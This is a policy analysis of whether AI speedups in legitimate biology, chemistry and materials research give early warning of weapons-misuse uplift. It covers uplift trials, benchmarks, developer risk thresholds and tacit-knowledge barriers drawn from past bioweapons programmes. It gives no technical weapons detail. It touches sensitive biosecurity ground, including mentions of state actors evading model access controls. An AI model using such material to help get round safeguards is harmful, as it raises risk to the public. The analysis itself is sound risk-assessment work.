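# Whether Progress in Beneficial Uses of AI Predicts Misuse Uplift in Biology, Chemistry and Materials

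## What is being predicted, and from what

Much of the knowledge, skill and equipment used to develop medicines, vaccines and industrial compounds could also be used to make weapons. Such research is called dual-use, and it is common in biology, chemistry and materials science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes artificial intelligence (AI) systems that now write experimental protocols, troubleshoot laboratory procedures, and design molecules and proteins. The report is the closest thing to an official view of the subject, because governments started the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It warns that the abilities that could speed up drug discovery may also help people who want to make biological or chemical weapons.

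Some people use this overlap to forecast misuse. They argue that when AI makes legitimate research faster, cheaper or more likely to succeed, it will soon give more help to people who want to cause harm, because both groups are held back by the same technical obstacles, or shared bottlenecks. If these bottlenecks matter most, governments and AI developers could treat research progress as an early warning and act before anyone gets hurt. Research progress would be of very little use for predicting misuse if malicious users mostly get stuck at other steps.

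### Progress and uplift

The rule relates beneficial-use progress to misuse uplift. Beneficial-use progress means the measured improvements AI brings to legitimate research in the time from idea to tested result, the money spent per experiment, the share of attempts that work, or the quality of the output. One of these can improve without the others. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-designed proteins often fail to work as intended, so laboratories still have to test them. The tools can still speed up research, because testing these designs takes much less time than devising designs by hand. Such a laboratory can save a lot of time even though most of its designs fail, so "AI progress" describes its situation poorly unless we say which measure we mean.

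Misuse uplift is how much more a person trying to cause harm can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. Measured as a chance of success, it is a subtraction:

uplift = (chance of success with the AI system) − (chance of success without it)

Uplift compares the chance of success with and without an AI system, for the same kind of person attempting the same task with the same time and money. The result depends on the kind of person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system raises a beginner's chance at some task from 2% to 5%, and a specialist's from 60% to 63%. The uplift is three percentage points in each case, but the beginner's chance has more than doubled, while the specialist's has grown by only a twentieth. A claim that a model "provides uplift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of person, the task and the baseline.

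A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers measure the effect of AI by comparing groups. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes human uplift studies as randomised trials in which people attempt a task with or without access to an AI model. Random assignment means the groups should differ in little else, so the results of the group without AI (the control group) estimate what the others would have achieved without it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) mentions an exercise in which students with no scientific training spent an hour using chatbots to look for information relevant to causing a pandemic. They found a good deal, but no control group tried the same task with a search engine, so nobody could tell how much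 the chatbots had added.

Choosing a baseline for measuring uplift is difficult because most trials give the control group ordinary internet access, which now includes AI. If researchers compare each new model only with the previous one, each increase may look small even as the total over several years grows large.

A benchmark score is a different thing again. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers put to an AI system directly, usually with expert scores for comparison. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That is a striking result about the model. It contains no beginner who has to frame the question, judge the answer and carry it out at a laboratory bench, and no control group that might have found the answer some other way. Epoch AI, a research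 group, made a related complaint about the tests that AI developers run: they arguably miss the physical bottlenecks on which sceptics rest their case, and trials in which people do physical work are probably needed to settle the matter. (Epoch AI still thought Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, largely justified in tightening its safeguards as a precaution.)

The forecasting rule uses "uplift" in the earlier sense of what a person could do if they tried, rather than the harm they actually cause. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of real cases, uses the word for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. How many people try is a separate matter, and it is one of the reasons Righetti (2025) gives in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for why rising scores on biological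 tests leave the actual risk to society unclear.

### Two kinds of system, two kinds of user

This report considers two kinds of AI systems. General language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn mainly from text and can explain, plan, advise and, increasingly, operate other software. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or propose molecules or sequences. Novice uplift is the gain these systems give people with little training, and expert uplift is the gain they give trained specialists or well-resourced teams.

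Sandbrink connected the two divisions in 2023, and most later writing follows the distinction. On this account, language models mainly widen access by putting existing knowledge within reach of people who could not have assembled or understood it before. Design tools mainly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm anyone could cause, because they let capable groups make things that nobody could make before. Together, the two kinds of tool could let more people reach that higher ceiling. A 2025 roundtable in Washington arrived at nearly the same scheme, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes as risk from diffusion and risk from amplification.

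The line between the families was never perfectly sharp, and it has blurred further. Sandbrink expected that language models might one day outdo specialised tools at design, and that design tools might also lower barriers if their proposals came to work without laboratory testing. General AI agents can now run specialised tools for users, and developers are adding chat interfaces to design software. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier these changes make the tools to use, or on whether beginners benefit more than experts.

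Tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing, is an obstacle to the whole scheme. Sandbrink argues that AI would affect some kinds of it more than others. Undocumented tweaks to a procedure and know-how scattered over several specialities can be put into words, so a good AI assistant could supply them. It could not supply the manual skill of an experienced laboratory worker, at least until robots take over the handling.

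Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, makes a similar division. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company elsewhere calls CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 when it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

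The CB-2 definition, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026, also keeps the baseline fixed as models improve. In that definition, "otherwise" refers to a world with nothing better than the best AI models of 2023.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model, released in September 2026. In their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

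### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is something observable that changes before the thing it is meant to predict, and does so reliably enough to act on. Public health offices use one when they measure virus levels in sewage. Infected people shed virus before the sickest of them reach hospital, so virus levels in sewage tend to rise before admissions do. To be as useful for predicting misuse uplift, progress in beneficial uses of AI would have to come before that uplift with similar reliability.

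To be a reliable predictor of misuse uplift, progress in beneficial uses would have to share a cause with it. Sewage readings keep predicting hospital admissions from one month to the next because both follow from infections. Without a shared cause, trends that rose together in the past can diverge at any time. Here the candidate cause is AI systems that ease bottlenecks shared by legitimate researchers and people seeking to cause harm. It is at least plausible that both groups can use the same systems, since Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Whether both groups face the same bottlenecks is more contested.

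Progress in beneficial uses can warn of misuse uplift only if it comes first. Legitimate laboratories have money, trained staff and no need to hide, so they are likely to benefit from a new system sooner than a clandestine group would. But their results can take months or years to be published, while a public model is available to everyone on the day of its release. The gain therefore has to be visible to an outside observer early enough to leave time to act.

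To predict misuse uplift, the size of a beneficial gain must also indicate the size of the uplift. In the sewage case, the same amount of virus led to fewer admissions once many people had immunity, so the old ratio would have overestimated them. The same problem can arise in projects with several stages. In a hypothetical project with two independent stages, AI raises the chance of passing one of them from 20% to 80%. A well-equipped laboratory passes the other stage 95% of the time, so its overall chance of success rises from 19% to 76%. A malicious beginner passes the other stage 1% of the time, so the beginner's overall chance rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. Success becomes four times as likely for both, but the laboratory gains 57 percentage points and the beginner gains 0.6. An observer who saw only the laboratory's results would learn that a bottleneck had eased, but almost nothing about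 the amount of uplift for the beginner.

The remaining difficulty is false alarms, which have already been a problem in biosecurity. BioWatch, a US government programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, often reacted to microbes that occur there naturally. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these false positives undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when the events being predicted are rare. If five of 100 published advances really did precede a jump in misuse uplift, an indicator that caught all five but also reacted to one in ten of the others would raise about 15 alarms, roughly two-thirds of them false. Beneficial research produces good news every week, so people would soon ignore a rule that treated all of it as a warning.

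### Why anyone wants an indirect sign

Given these demands, it would be simpler to measure misuse itself, but there is very little to measure. Bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, as Righetti notes, so there are too few cases to show a trend. People who plan them hide what they do, and much of governments' relevant information, particularly on state programmes, is classified.

An AI company may not know its users' purpose even when it has a record of their requests. In September 2026, Dustin Volz reported in The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company had stopped several scientists whose work with its models could have helped to develop such weapons. Anthropic could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate, because research of the kind that leads to vaccines can look the same.

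The most direct test of uplift would be a trial in which volunteers tried to make a real weapon, with and without AI, but no responsible institution could run one, for both ethical and legal reasons. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or publish the results, risk violating national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators therefore use harmless proxy tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, in place of dangerous ones. Relying on a proxy task means accepting a small version of the forecasting rule, that success at a benign task is evidence about success at a harmful one.

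Direct studies are also slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one participant at the Washington roundtable observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022. Beneficial research, by contrast, is plentiful, and much of it is public. A laboratory that reports a working product has also taken the AI's advice all the way through physical experiments, which benchmarks do not do.

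### The official picture in 2026

The chapter on biological and chemical risks in Bengio and colleagues (February 2026) leaves the central question open. AI systems match or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks, but real-world trials give mixed evidence of uplift. The chapter says the main gap in the evidence is how to estimate risk from demonstrated capability. Evaluations usually examine one AI tool at a time, but a real project might use several, so nobody knows whether evaluations overstate or understate the danger. Chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones.

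During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models as a precaution. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies did so because they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that a current model could give meaningful help of the CB-1 kind.

Experts also disagree about whether AI will mainly make people with expertise more efficient or enable people with hardly any. The answer affects how much could be learned about misuse from beneficial research, because trained scientists with proper laboratories produce most of that research. Their gains are a more natural guide to what AI would do for an expert team than for a beginner working alone.

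## The case that beneficial progress gives early warning of misuse

A team developing a vaccine has to read the literature, plan experiments, design molecules and work out why an experiment failed. A team developing a biological weapon would have to do much of the same work. The case for treating beneficial progress as an early warning starts from this overlap. People who make the case usually state only part of it, but in its strongest form it runs as follows:

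1. Legitimate and malicious projects have much of their knowledge, planning, troubleshooting and design work in common.
2. AI makes that work easier whatever the user intends.
3. Legitimate users are far more numerous and better equipped than malicious ones, so the gains from AI show among them first.
4. A visible speedup in legitimate research therefore warns of misuse uplift to come.

The argument also has a reassuring version. If AI has not yet sped up the work of well-funded laboratories, it is unlikely to have transformed the work of a secret group or an amateur. Although this version is similar to the first, it needs premises of its own.

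### How much of the work is shared

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the first premise by comparing the steps of a deliberate biological attack with those of legitimate research that ends in a laboratory accident. Both begin with an idea, go through planning and design, and then move to physical execution, in which people obtain and handle materials. Much of the information gathered during planning could serve either purpose, because "the underlying scientific processes are the same regardless of the intended use."

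The two paths also differ in that the legitimate one includes a step for winning research funding, while the malicious one includes turning a product into a weapon and deliberately releasing it.

AI developers have run into the same overlap when trying to make their models safer by removing dangerous biology from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, explains that knowledge of biological sequences and pathogens lets models assist with vaccine development, but "these same capabilities could potentially help malicious actors". Developers struggle to remove all the dangerous information without also making the model worse at beneficial biology. This is decent evidence for the first premise, because if the two kinds of knowledge were separate, developers could easily remove one and keep the other.

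The overlap is probably larger in some fields than in others. The Forum also lists an experimental idea for specialised models that would excel at medical diagnosis but lack the knowledge required for weapons. If developers can build such models, diagnosis must share less with weapons work than vaccine research does, and progress in diagnosis would be a weaker warning of misuse. Batalis's comparison covers only research that uses or produces pathogens and toxins, so it does not directly support treating progress in other areas, such as battery materials, as a warning.

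The first premise also leaves a gap, because two projects can share nine steps out of ten and still get stuck at different places. The argument works only if the shared steps include the ones that actually stop malicious users. Batalis gives a reason to doubt that they do, arguing that much of what a chatbot offers is already available in published papers, laboratory guides and online videos. Making it easier to find would then add less than it seems to.

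Physical work is the other obvious obstacle. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) accepts that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, but adds that such barriers "are not absolute". *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes a little further and describes the physical bottlenecks as weakening. The early-warning argument needs something like the Belfer Center's view, because if the physical barriers stayed as high as ever, AI could make trivial all the desk work that beneficial and harmful projects share without much change in who could build a weapon.

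### Help whatever the user intends

The second premise follows fairly naturally from how models learn. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities in the company's models, explains that language models train on scientific papers, books and online discussions, and absorb virology and genetic engineering along with other subjects. General improvement in biology may be enough to make a model useful to someone who wants a weapon, even if nobody teaches it about weapons.

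*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, discusses the virology troubleshooting test on which o3 outscored most experts. It argues that people "pursuing negative outcomes" could use the same ability "just as effectively" as legitimate researchers.

This is persuasive if we compare two virologists of equal skill who differ only in their aims, but much less so if we compare a virologist with a beginner. An AI system can give both of them the same answer, but the virologist is more likely to notice when it is wrong. This difference matters because current systems do make mistakes. Specialists who tested Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic found it useful for fast, broad research but also overconfident and prone to invent citations. The second premise therefore combines a claim about intent, which looks right, with a claim about skill, which needs separate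 support.

It also assumes that everyone gets the same help, which developers are working hard to prevent. OpenAI trains its public models to answer sensitive biology questions with high-level explanations that experts can use, but without the detail novices would need. It also plans to give vetted institutions fuller access. If these measures work, an approved laboratory could speed up a great deal while an anonymous user of the same model gained very little, so the laboratory's progress would overstate the danger.

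Safeguards may not work well, because a harmful request can look just like a legitimate one. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a newer form of this problem. AI agents that write software can modify specialised biological models or build new tools, as well as run existing ones. Safeguards will probably need more work before they can tell harmful coding from ordinary scientific programming. The harder it is to tell harmful users from legitimate ones, the stronger the second premise becomes.

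### Who gains first

The third premise is plausible largely because legitimate users far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 legitimate laboratories and one malicious group each have a 1% chance per month of finding a valuable new use for an AI system. About ten laboratories would find one in the first month, while the malicious group would take more than eight years on average. Legitimate users would have a long head start even if they were no more skilled than the malicious group, and in practice most are better trained and equipped than an amateur.

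The head start shrinks as soon as somebody publishes. Scientists publish partly so that others can repeat their work, and Batalis notes that papers often include detailed methods. A malicious group could copy a successful approach and skip the eight years of searching. The publication that alerts an outside observer would then also help the group, leaving little time to act on the warning.

A recent case shows how people already draw this inference. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report a Stanford team's announcement in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus, the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. They describe growing alarm about such advances. Consistent with the third premise, a legitimate laboratory did this first and announced it publicly. It is unknown whether any malicious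 group is now closer to doing something similar.

The third premise is weaker for governments because it assumes that malicious users are few and badly equipped, which fits a lone amateur but not a state weapons programme. Volz reported that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that, between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five of the suspicious cases it disclosed in September 2026. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses, which means enhancing a pathogen to study it and its potential to start a pandemic. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence of an imminent attack, but it concluded that "significant dual-use research efforts are associated with state actors of concern", and that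 these actors routinely get around its access controls.

A state laboratory with money, specialists and access to the latest models might benefit from AI just as early as a university or a drug company, and it would have no reason to announce it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* even allows that new risks may "materialize ahead of their potential scientific benefits". This could easily happen if observers measured the benefits late. The Belfer Center points out that a promising drug candidate from AI still has to go through animal studies and clinical trials, so someone who waited for approved medicines would see the gain years after AI had gained the underlying ability. The early-warning argument is stronger when it relies on signs from early laboratory work.

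A legitimate laboratory's gains from AI are a better guide to how much AI would help an expert team than to how much it would help an amateur. But the expert team may benefit so early that the laboratory's gains give little warning. An amateur would probably benefit much later, which leaves more time to respond, though to weaker evidence.

It therefore matters which of these users is the greater concern, and experts worry about both. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts in 2026, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Of those surveyed, 70% believed that AI either already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon or will increase it within two to three years. They saw the main threat as lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*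 likewise argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most.

### Dual-use claims and predictions

Many people cited in support of the early-warning argument endorse only its first two premises. They hold that the same AI abilities can be used for good and harm. That could be true whether or not progress in medicine comes before misuse uplift or indicates how large the uplift will be.

In June 2025, for example, OpenAI warned that "the same underlying capabilities driving progress" could help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled people to create weapons. It expected its next models to reach its High capability level, at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, and it cited the overlap between beneficial and harmful capabilities to justify preparing safeguards in advance. But it cautioned that even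 its own capability assessments "can't definitively predict real-world misuse", because they rest on assumptions that are hard to test, and it did not propose to forecast misuse from research progress. The pace of ordinary drug discovery is a less direct sign than those assessments, which test for dangerous abilities, and presumably a less certain one.

OpenAI used nearly the same words a year later in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which again traced the benefits and the risks to "the same capabilities". It followed the April launch of GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. The Frontier Model Forum's remark about vaccines is limited in the same way. It concerns the difficulty of removing knowledge from a model, and the Forum draws no conclusion from it about timing.

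In September 2026 a researcher at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reported the remark for the news site Semafor and added that any advances raise the risk of misuse. The researcher's comment is a dual-use claim. Chivers's addition is closer to a prediction because it links progress to greater risk, but Chivers does not say how much the risk would rise or how soon.

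The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also treated AI's abilities as a sign of danger when they jointly called for laws against using AI to create biological weapons. According to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, they pointed out that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions. They did not rely on evidence that AI had sped up work in legitimate laboratories.

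The AI Frontiers commentary says that organisations put great effort into testing models because they expected the discovery of a dangerous ability to be an early warning, "the canary in the coal mine". That warning comes from testing the model itself, not from progress in beneficial research. The commentary also criticises the lack of adequate safeguards when the warning came, and notes that building them can take months. A warning based on research progress would have the same problem, since it would be of little use if it came three months early and the response took six.

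The Belfer Center comes closest to treating beneficial progress as an indicator of misuse risk. It mainly makes the familiar claim that "the same tools" behind better medicines can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts that a weapon requires. But in a passage on precision medicine, which tailors treatment to a patient's genes and other characteristics, it also recommends watching the field as it develops, because this "will shed light on the interplay between the medical benefit and emerging risk". The passage does not specify what to measure or what result should cause concern.

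Anthropic already makes limited use of a model's performance on beneficial tasks to assess its potential for misuse. Its February 2026 risk report considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could help an expert-backed team develop novel weapons. Part of the evidence is BioMysteryBench, a test of hard analytical problems in biology that have beneficial uses. Anthropic considers the test "nevertheless informative" because it indicates how far the model could accelerate scientific research in general. But the company gives this evidence little weight. It still judged the risk to be low, "with substantial uncertainty", even though the model scored slightly above the human baseline.

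### When slow progress is reassuring

Anthropic judged the risk low because of the model's limited capabilities. The reassuring version of the general argument is similar, but it is based on what well-funded laboratories have not managed to do with AI.

The warning version holds only if a speedup in legitimate laboratories is a good sign that misuse uplift will follow. The reassuring version holds only if misuse uplift is unlikely without such a speedup. Neither condition implies the other. Suppose an observer initially sees a 10% chance of a sharp rise in misuse uplift over the next few years. The table gives invented figures for two possible worlds.

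| What AI mostly does | Chance of a visible speedup if uplift is coming | Chance of a visible speedup if it is not | Chance of uplift after a speedup | Chance of uplift after no speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps laboratories in ways that malicious users cannot exploit | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives beginners what laboratories already have | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7% |

In 1,000 such periods, uplift would follow 100, and a speedup would appear in 90 of those. A speedup would also appear in 540 of the other 900. Uplift would therefore follow only 90 of the 630 periods with a speedup, or about 14%, which is the first result.

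In the first world, a speedup hardly changes the observer's estimate, because laboratories often speed up for reasons that do not help anyone build a weapon, but the lack of a speedup is quite reassuring. In the second world, a speedup is alarming, but its absence only lowers the estimate from 10% to 7%. An observer could reasonably treat a speedup as a warning and take little comfort from its absence, or do the opposite, depending on which world seems more likely.

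Good equipment and trained staff help legitimate laboratories make the most of a new AI system, so their gains should show first. But these laboratories also have less need of some kinds of help. A clear explanation of basic virology might help a beginner a lot but does little for a professional virologist. If AI mainly supplies knowledge that professionals already have, it could give novices real uplift while leaving the best laboratories about as productive as before.

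A model that disappoints world-class specialists may still help beginners. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 is consistent with this. It judged that the model had reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training, but not CB-2, the threshold for replacing scarce experts. This is not a clean comparison of beginners with experts, because the two thresholds involve different tasks as well as different people.

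The argument that a lack of beneficial progress implies a lack of misuse uplift looks stronger for expert weapons teams. They face many of the same scientific problems as a leading laboratory, so if AI cannot help the laboratory with those problems, it probably cannot help them either. But beneficial research may show no speedup even when AI could help. Scientists may not have adopted the latest systems yet, or they may have saved months in the laboratory and then lost them waiting for a clinical trial to start, a delay that a secret weapons team would not face.

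Direct tests of models have a similar weakness, because they may not bring out everything a model can do. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but finds the evidence thin. Most of the case rests on the model's failure to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have assessed the model on these points, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model on one automated design task. They worry that the model might have done better with a larger budget, and recommend that Anthropic report how its score changes as the budget grows. Slow progress in laboratories is likewise more reassuring when scientists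 have spent serious time and money trying to make current AI systems useful.

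## The case that beneficial progress is a poor guide to misuse

Critics of the early-warning argument raise two nearly opposite objections. Some think that research progress makes misuse look closer than it is. A malicious group has to find materials and somewhere to work, hide its activities and hold a team together, and a better research tool helps little with these tasks. Others think that research progress comes too late to serve as a warning, because a medicine has to be safe, effective and approved before most people hear of it, and something harmful does not. A government that accepted the first objection would give less weight to reports of research progress, while one that accepted the second would want to act before any such reports appeared.

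### Obstacles that research tools leave in place

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the published research and lists only four studies of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. One was the uncontrolled student exercise that Sandbrink mentions. In another, RAND, a US research institute, split 45 people into groups that had either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and the groups with the model did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI ran a similar test with 100 people, half biology PhDs and half undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models but published few details. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three studies that included a comparison with the internet.

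Trials this small can miss a real effect, and the models in them are now very old. Peppin and colleagues concluded in December 2024 that biological harms from AI "remain a future risk rather than an immediate threat". OpenAI and Anthropic have since become more worried. OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, and Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities.

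The rest of the review is less dated, because it depends less on how capable the models are. Chatbots mostly supply information, which is typically most useful early in an attacker's project. Peppin and colleagues found no empirical study that linked better information to success at the later stages, where the need for equipment, materials and specialist training remains a major barrier.

Obstacles other than technical ability keep the expected number of successful attacks small, but AI could still increase it. Righetti's model of lone attackers multiplies the number of people by the share with the technical ability, the share who would try and the share whom the authorities would not stop. If AI doubled the share with the technical ability and changed nothing else, the expected number of successful attacks would also double.

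Intent is the factor that a laboratory is least able to measure. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people who could do harm evidently do not want to. Their lack of intent is a reason to expect little harm, but it does not show that AI would provide little uplift to someone who Intended harm.

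*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, 2025) concentrates on specialised biological tools. It describes research as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and finds that AI adds most at the design stage and in coming up with ideas beforehand. The tools "do not necessarily reduce the bottlenecks" in physical production, although automated laboratories might do so later. The report also says governments should judge threats by four factors from an earlier Academies framework: how usable the technology is, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what attackers would need, and how far others could limit the damage. Speedups in legitimate research bear mainly on the first factor.

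Part of the committee's assessment is already out of date. In March 2025 it found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. The Stanford team's AI-designed virus came seventeen months later. The committee's finding about physical production may hold for longer, but it also describes the tools of early 2025.

Peppin and colleagues use beneficial work as evidence about misuse. They note that protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold were less useful to drug designers than structures measured in experiments. They take shortcomings like this as a sign that biological design tools pose limited danger for now. They are applying the reassuring version of the early-warning argument to expert users, for whom it is most plausible. But they also expect these tools to improve unevenly, because biological data is expensive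 to produce and much of it is private. Weak results in one year therefore might not be grounds for reassurance about the next.

### What past weapons programmes found hard

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, spent more than a decade studying why weapons programmes fail. Her cases include the large US and Soviet programmes and the smaller covert ones of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she concludes that developing bioweapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely achieves the expected results however much a programme spends.

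In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation centres on tacit knowledge. She describes a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a plant elsewhere in the country had to produce. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions, but production still took five years to achieve. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the original institute came to work with them. Adapting the method to local equipment and conditions took years of further testing, and the result differed from the original design. If a state facility with official instructions struggled this much, one might expect an amateur with instructions from a chatbot to struggle more.

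Published science leaves out just as much. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of the book, mentions a well-known virus study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and resulted in an eight-page paper.

*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) follows the sociologist Harry Collins in dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but have not. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill learned through practice, often beside somebody who already has it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have learned to combine different specialities. Sandbrink's view that AI could supply unwritten know-how but not manual skill fits the first two kinds. It is also hard to see how an AI assistant would replace a team that has worked together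 for years.

Legitimate beginners run into the same difficulty. Jefferson and colleagues cite studies of student teams in iGEM, an annual competition to engineer biological systems. The students had guidance from senior academics, but those with biology training still did most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn it gave up after a few weeks because there was not enough time to pick up the basics. These studies predate modern chatbots, so they do not show how much AI would have helped.

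The early-warning argument is weakest for skills that legitimate researchers do not need. According to a George Mason University (2024) summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work, even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily turn into weapons expertise, and new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. A laboratory could become much more productive with AI without anyone learning how AI would affect the skills specific to weapons work.

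Secrecy makes learning harder still. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that covert programmes have more difficulty than open ones because hiding restricts the spread of knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work for security reasons, according to Eden and colleagues. Unlike a university laboratory, a group in hiding has few chances to ask a colleague, invite a visitor or advertise for a specialist.

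But secrecy could also make AI more valuable to a malicious group than to a laboratory. People who can't risk consulting experts might gain a lot from a chatbot that may add little for a scientist with expert colleagues. A laboratory's modest gains would then understate how much AI helps a covert group, at least with problems that written advice can solve.

Anyone watching AI progress could easily repeat a mistake that intelligence analysts have made. Kathleen Vogel, author of *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, argues that US analysts concentrate on written knowledge and on what a technology can do, and neglect tacit skill and the social setting (Patel 2013, a write-up of a talk on the book). Before the 2003 Iraq war, technical specialists found an account of Iraqi weapons laboratories from an informant known as "Curveball" so compelling that they did not seek further confirmation. He claimed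 to be a chemical engineer, but Vogel says that non-technical colleagues could have told them he was really a taxi driver. Published reports of AI speedups are also technical accounts of what worked, and they contain very little about who else could make it work.

### Whether tacit knowledge is overrated

Some researchers think this literature has made people complacent. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They use historical examples to argue that the main elements of success in a technical project can be put into words. They then report conversations with three AI models from 2024. In their judgement, the models gave accurate guidance and could already have helped a motivated person towards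 a weapon. In a June 2025 version, they also criticised benchmarks for overlooking help to both skilled and unskilled people.

If they are right, the argument that research progress overstates the danger is much weaker, because the knowledge that AI can supply would be a large part of what malicious users lack. Those users would still need materials and somewhere to work.

The Belfer Center thinks that AI tools can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes AI as the latest step in a nearly century-long, sharp decline in the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reads the same history differently. She points out that people have predicted "de-skilling" with each new technology since the 1980s, and that access to technology was not what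 held programmes back.

Past programmes are an imperfect guide to what a small modern group could do. Eden and colleagues describe a Soviet programme with rigid central planning, political interference and faked results, and a US programme with poor coordination and low priority. Some of these problems are typical of large bureaucracies, and a small group may not have them. Despite its waste, the Soviet programme produced biological agents by the ton.

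Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that arguments like Brent and McKelvey's define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that somebody could write down. AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would miss. Even flawless instructions would not give a beginner laboratory skills or the judgement to adapt a method to local conditions.

Neither side has quite the evidence it needs. Brent and McKelvey's conversations are evidence of what models could explain in 2024, but explaining an experiment accurately is far from completing one. The Soviet cases show people failing with written instructions, but those people could not ask the instructions questions or get suggestions about what to try next. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks a list of instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to be enough, but asks how more interactive teaching and greater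 automation might lower the barrier. She also expects the usefulness of AI to vary with the stage of the work and with how well people can already absorb new knowledge.

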